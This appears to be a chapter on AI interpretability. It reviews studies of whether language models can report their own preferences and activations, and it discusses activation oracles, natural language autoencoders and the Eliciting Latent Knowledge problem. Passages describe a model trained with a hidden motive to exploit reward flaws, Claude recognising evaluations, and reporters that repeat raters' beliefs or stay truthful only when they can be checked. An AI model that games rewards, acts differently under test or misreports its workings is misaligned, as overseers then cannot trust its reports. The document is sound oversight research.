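A rejected applicant may want to know how much each factor counted, as well as whether removing one would have changed the result. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini can report this. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one type of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a flat. Each choice involved five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight ω_i between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option o with the higher total

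Σ_i ω_i o_i

where o_i is the option's value on attribute i, adjusted to a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for natural light, −20 for ceiling height and 0 for everything else. A flat with values of 0.8 for light and 0.5 for height scores 48 − 10 = 38. Another with 0.5 and 0.1 scores 30 − 2 = 28, so he takes the first.

The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights behind those choices. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. Because the weights were random, the models could not use common sense to guess, for example, that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings.

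In a second round, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested reports about 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had received no training on these characters and relied on their existing assumptions. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the weights that fitted the models' choices.

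| What the model reported on | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

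The first row is a control. The original models had not learned the random preferences and could not guess them, so the reports in the next rows must depend on something the models learned in training.

A correlation of 0.74 is close to the highest that researchers have found for people reporting their own weights, about 0.80. But the reports account for only about 55% of the variation in the weights (0.74² = 0.55), so a report could easily misstate the importance of one factor in one person's case.

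The last row matters most for explainability, because training on one set of preferences improved reports about another. This result is also less well controlled. The models' existing assumptions about what Jean Valjean would want are not random, so general knowledge could shape both the choices and the reports without the reports drawing on the process that produced the choices. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Training on choices may also have given the models a tendency to describe themselves in matching terms. The researchers tested only the weighing of attributes, so the improvement might not extend to other kinds of reasoning.

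### Whether a model explains itself best

If models have special access to their own workings, a model trained to explain itself should do so better than another model trained to explain it. Li's team tested this by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a similar-sized model from Meta, to explain themselves and each other. The table gives the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Task | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
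|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a hint | Qwen | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Removing a hint | Llama | 63.8% | 56.7% |
| Replacing activations | Qwen | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Replacing activations | Llama | 48.6% | 41.7% |

Each model was better at explaining itself. Li and colleagues call this privileged access, but the advantage may have little to do with insight.

In the hint task, a copy of Qwen can ignore the hint, answer the question itself and report that answer. The answer will often match Qwen's, whereas Llama makes different mistakes. The copy would then be predicting Qwen's answers without detecting what causes them. Plunkett and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier experiment by Binder and others, in which models learned to predict their own outputs better than other models could.

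The results for the activation task are also ambiguous. When the researchers withheld the replacement activation from the copy of Qwen, it still scored 59.9%, more than Llama scored with the activation. So Qwen kept over half of its lead without access to the internal state it was supposedly explaining.

The closely related Llama-3-8B described features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as the model itself did, scoring 77.0 out of 100 against 76.2. Qwen scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a component to convert the small model's activations into the large model's format. Explainers generally did better the more their activations resembled the target's, so their success seems to depend more on this similarity than on self-knowledge.

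An auditor who doubts a model's reports about itself could instead train a closely related model to explain it.

### Asking questions about activations

Activation oracles make this separation explicit. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe them as language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The researchers write a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, they change the oracle's own activation h to

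h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

where v is the activation from the target and the double bars mean length. The formula adds v after scaling it to the length of h. If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the formula adds (6, 8). Activations from different layers therefore arrive at a similar strength.

Researchers train the oracle on about a million examples. They know the answers because they have the original text. Some examples are questions about instructions the target was following, some are yes-or-no questions about the text, and in others the oracle must predict the words just before or after the activations.

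One danger is text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the text from the target's activations and answers from that text. Suppose a customer writes "I want my money back now!" and somebody asks the oracle whether the target represents the customer as angry. An oracle that recovers the sentence can answer yes without learning anything about how the target processed it.

The researchers therefore tested the oracles on knowledge absent from the text. In one test, they used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the models' internals. In another test, models had learned facts about fictional people, and the prompt gave only a name. When asked about details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for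 open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained oracles. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

So the oracles extract some hidden information, but most of their answers in these tests were wrong. They also answer even when the activations don't contain the answer, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, found that better training conversations and using several layers at once improved the oracles, but it reports that they still hallucinate frequently. It adds that in many settings people could learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

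Asking a question repeatedly helps filter out guesses. On a version of the secret-word test where 46.6% of single answers were right, Bauer and colleagues asked for ten answers and kept a result only if at least eight agreed. The results they kept were right 94.3% of the time but covered only 19.4% of cases. This filter would miss any mistake that the oracle makes consistently, and the researchers could calculate the error rate only because they already knew the secret words.

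### Turning activations into text and back

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no such questions. It uses two copies of the target model. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from these paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction ĥ is close to h.

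The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many activations. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the score is 0.70. The systems in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Text can get a high score without being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained them on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had been asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. The method starts from one model's plausible guesses about another, and later training has to improve on them. To check for a code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French.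 The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The system can still be wrong. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it falsely claimed that the passage mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Training could reward a false claim like this if the claim lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose the error is 0.30 with the claim and 0.33 without it, because the reconstructor can infer from the chronicle's name that the subject is Korean royal history.

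The researchers tested this by deleting individual claims. On average, removing true claims hurt the reconstruction most, and removing false claims hurt it less if they were unrelated to the subject than if they were related. But the differences were too noisy to identify which claims in a single explanation were false. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstruction improved, so a higher reconstruction score does not mean a more truthful explanation.

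The method is used for its claims about how the model interpreted the input. When these are false, they are much harder to catch than false claims about the input itself, which anyone can check by reading it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details, give more weight to claims that recur over neighbouring tokens, and look for other evidence. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

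Researchers can also edit an explanation and test the effect. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the explanation suggested that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they made this addition strong enough, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change succeeded only about half the time, but it would hardly have worked at all if the explanation were unrelated to the model's computation.

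Some claims cannot be checked directly, such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised an evaluation on 26% of problems from the coding test SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. As an indirect check, the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and the measured rate fell or stayed the same. They also added or subtracted a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose or fell as expected. These results support comparisons between tests but not the 26% figure itself, partly because a transcript counts as positive if any one of 50 sampled explanations mentions an evaluation.

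The method did help in an audit where the researchers knew the answer, although most attempts still failed. An AI auditor had to find the hidden motivation of a model that the researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the explanations and in less than 3% without them.

### Why approval rewards what people already believe

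*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a more general difficulty. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. But a thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The system might then represent internally that the diamond is gone, even though the video looks good.

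The owners therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They want a direct translator, which reports what the system represents as true. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

Suppose raters judge 1,000 reports, approve each one that matches their own belief, and hold false beliefs in 50 cases. The direct translator contradicts the raters in those 50 cases.

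| Reporter | Cases where raters are right | Cases where raters are wrong | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Human simulator | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Training for approval therefore favours the human simulator. Even careful, honest raters who reward every report they believe to be true can train the reporter to repeat their mistakes.

Training only on cases where the raters are certainly right would not favour either reporter. Even if the raters could recognise all 50 bad cases and discard them, both reporters would receive 950 approvals out of 950. Their answers would differ later, when the owners asked about a theft that people could not detect.

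By the same argument, raters may prefer a plausible explanation to an accurate one. If they expect arithmetic to involve carrying digits, they will approve of Claude's description of the schoolbook method and may reject an accurate account of two parallel paths.

### Proposed remedies

Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to favour the direct translator, and for each looked for a conceivable situation in which it would fail. No method met this demanding standard, but they did not claim that the failures were likely, and they allowed that fairly simple methods might work in practice.

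One option is to give raters more cameras, more time, or AI assistants that help them understand what happened. If this reduced their false beliefs from 50 cases to 10, the direct translator would receive 990 approvals. The simulator would still receive 1,000, by learning to imitate the better-informed raters. It would be wrong less often, but training would still favor it wherever the system has information that its raters can't get.

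A penalty for complexity might reverse the ranking. Predicting human beliefs seems to require a model of how people think, while a translator only has to look up a fact that the system already represents. If each unit of complexity subtracts one approval, and the translator has a complexity of 20 and the simulator 100, the translator wins by 930 to 900. The authors concede, however, that an advanced system might represent the world in terms very unlike ours. If translating those terms raised the translator's complexity to 200, its score would drop to 750, below the simulator's. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, because a difficult translation could take longer than imitating a person.

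Consistency checks could also help, because people often contradict themselves and a reporter that imitates them might give incompatible answers to related questions. But a reporter that simulates a careful person would pass these checks, because someone fooled by a good picture of the diamond can hold false beliefs that are consistent with each other: the diamond is there, nobody moved it, and the alarm had no reason to ring.

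The methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid parts of this problem. The natural language autoencoder is rewarded for reconstructing an activation rather than for a rater's approval, which removes the direct incentive to please people. But this also rewards false text if it helps with the reconstruction, as the Korean chronicle shows. Consistent answers from an activation oracle are more reliable on average, though any particular one may still be wrong.

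### When experiments can replace approval

Training on interventions changes the totals. Suppose the 1,000 reports answer questions like Li's, such as whether removing a hint would change an answer, and the developer scores them by making the change and running the model. Raters would have been wrong in 50 cases, but their judgments no longer affect the scores. A model that reports truthfully now earns 1,000 points, and one that reports what raters would believe earns 950.

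But this works only for questions that an experiment can settle. A reporter could be truthful whenever a developer can check the answer and otherwise give the answer people expect. It would also earn 1,000 points, so the training score could not distinguish it from one that is always truthful. Such a reporter need not be deliberately deceptive. It might have learned to predict the results of interventions, and be able to answer other questions only with the kind of explanation that people usually write.

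Researchers can leave some kinds of checkable question out of training and test the reporter on them later. The existing preferences in Plunkett's study and the secret words in the tests of activation oracles served this purpose. Good results make it more likely that the reporter will also answer uncheckable questions truthfully. But these tests can include only checkable questions, and a reporter's accuracy may depend on whether a question can be checked.

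Better experiments can at least reduce the number of questions that can't be checked. Suppose the retailer's model reports that it ranked an applicant lower because her two-year employment gap suggested outdated skills. Removing the gap and running the model again shows how much the gap counted, but not why. The model might instead have treated it as a sign of unreliability. To test this, the retailer could leave the gap in and add a recent course in the relevant skills. The penalty should shrink more if the model was reacting to outdated skills than if it was reacting to unreliability. This evidence would still be indirect, since the course might also make her seem more reliable.
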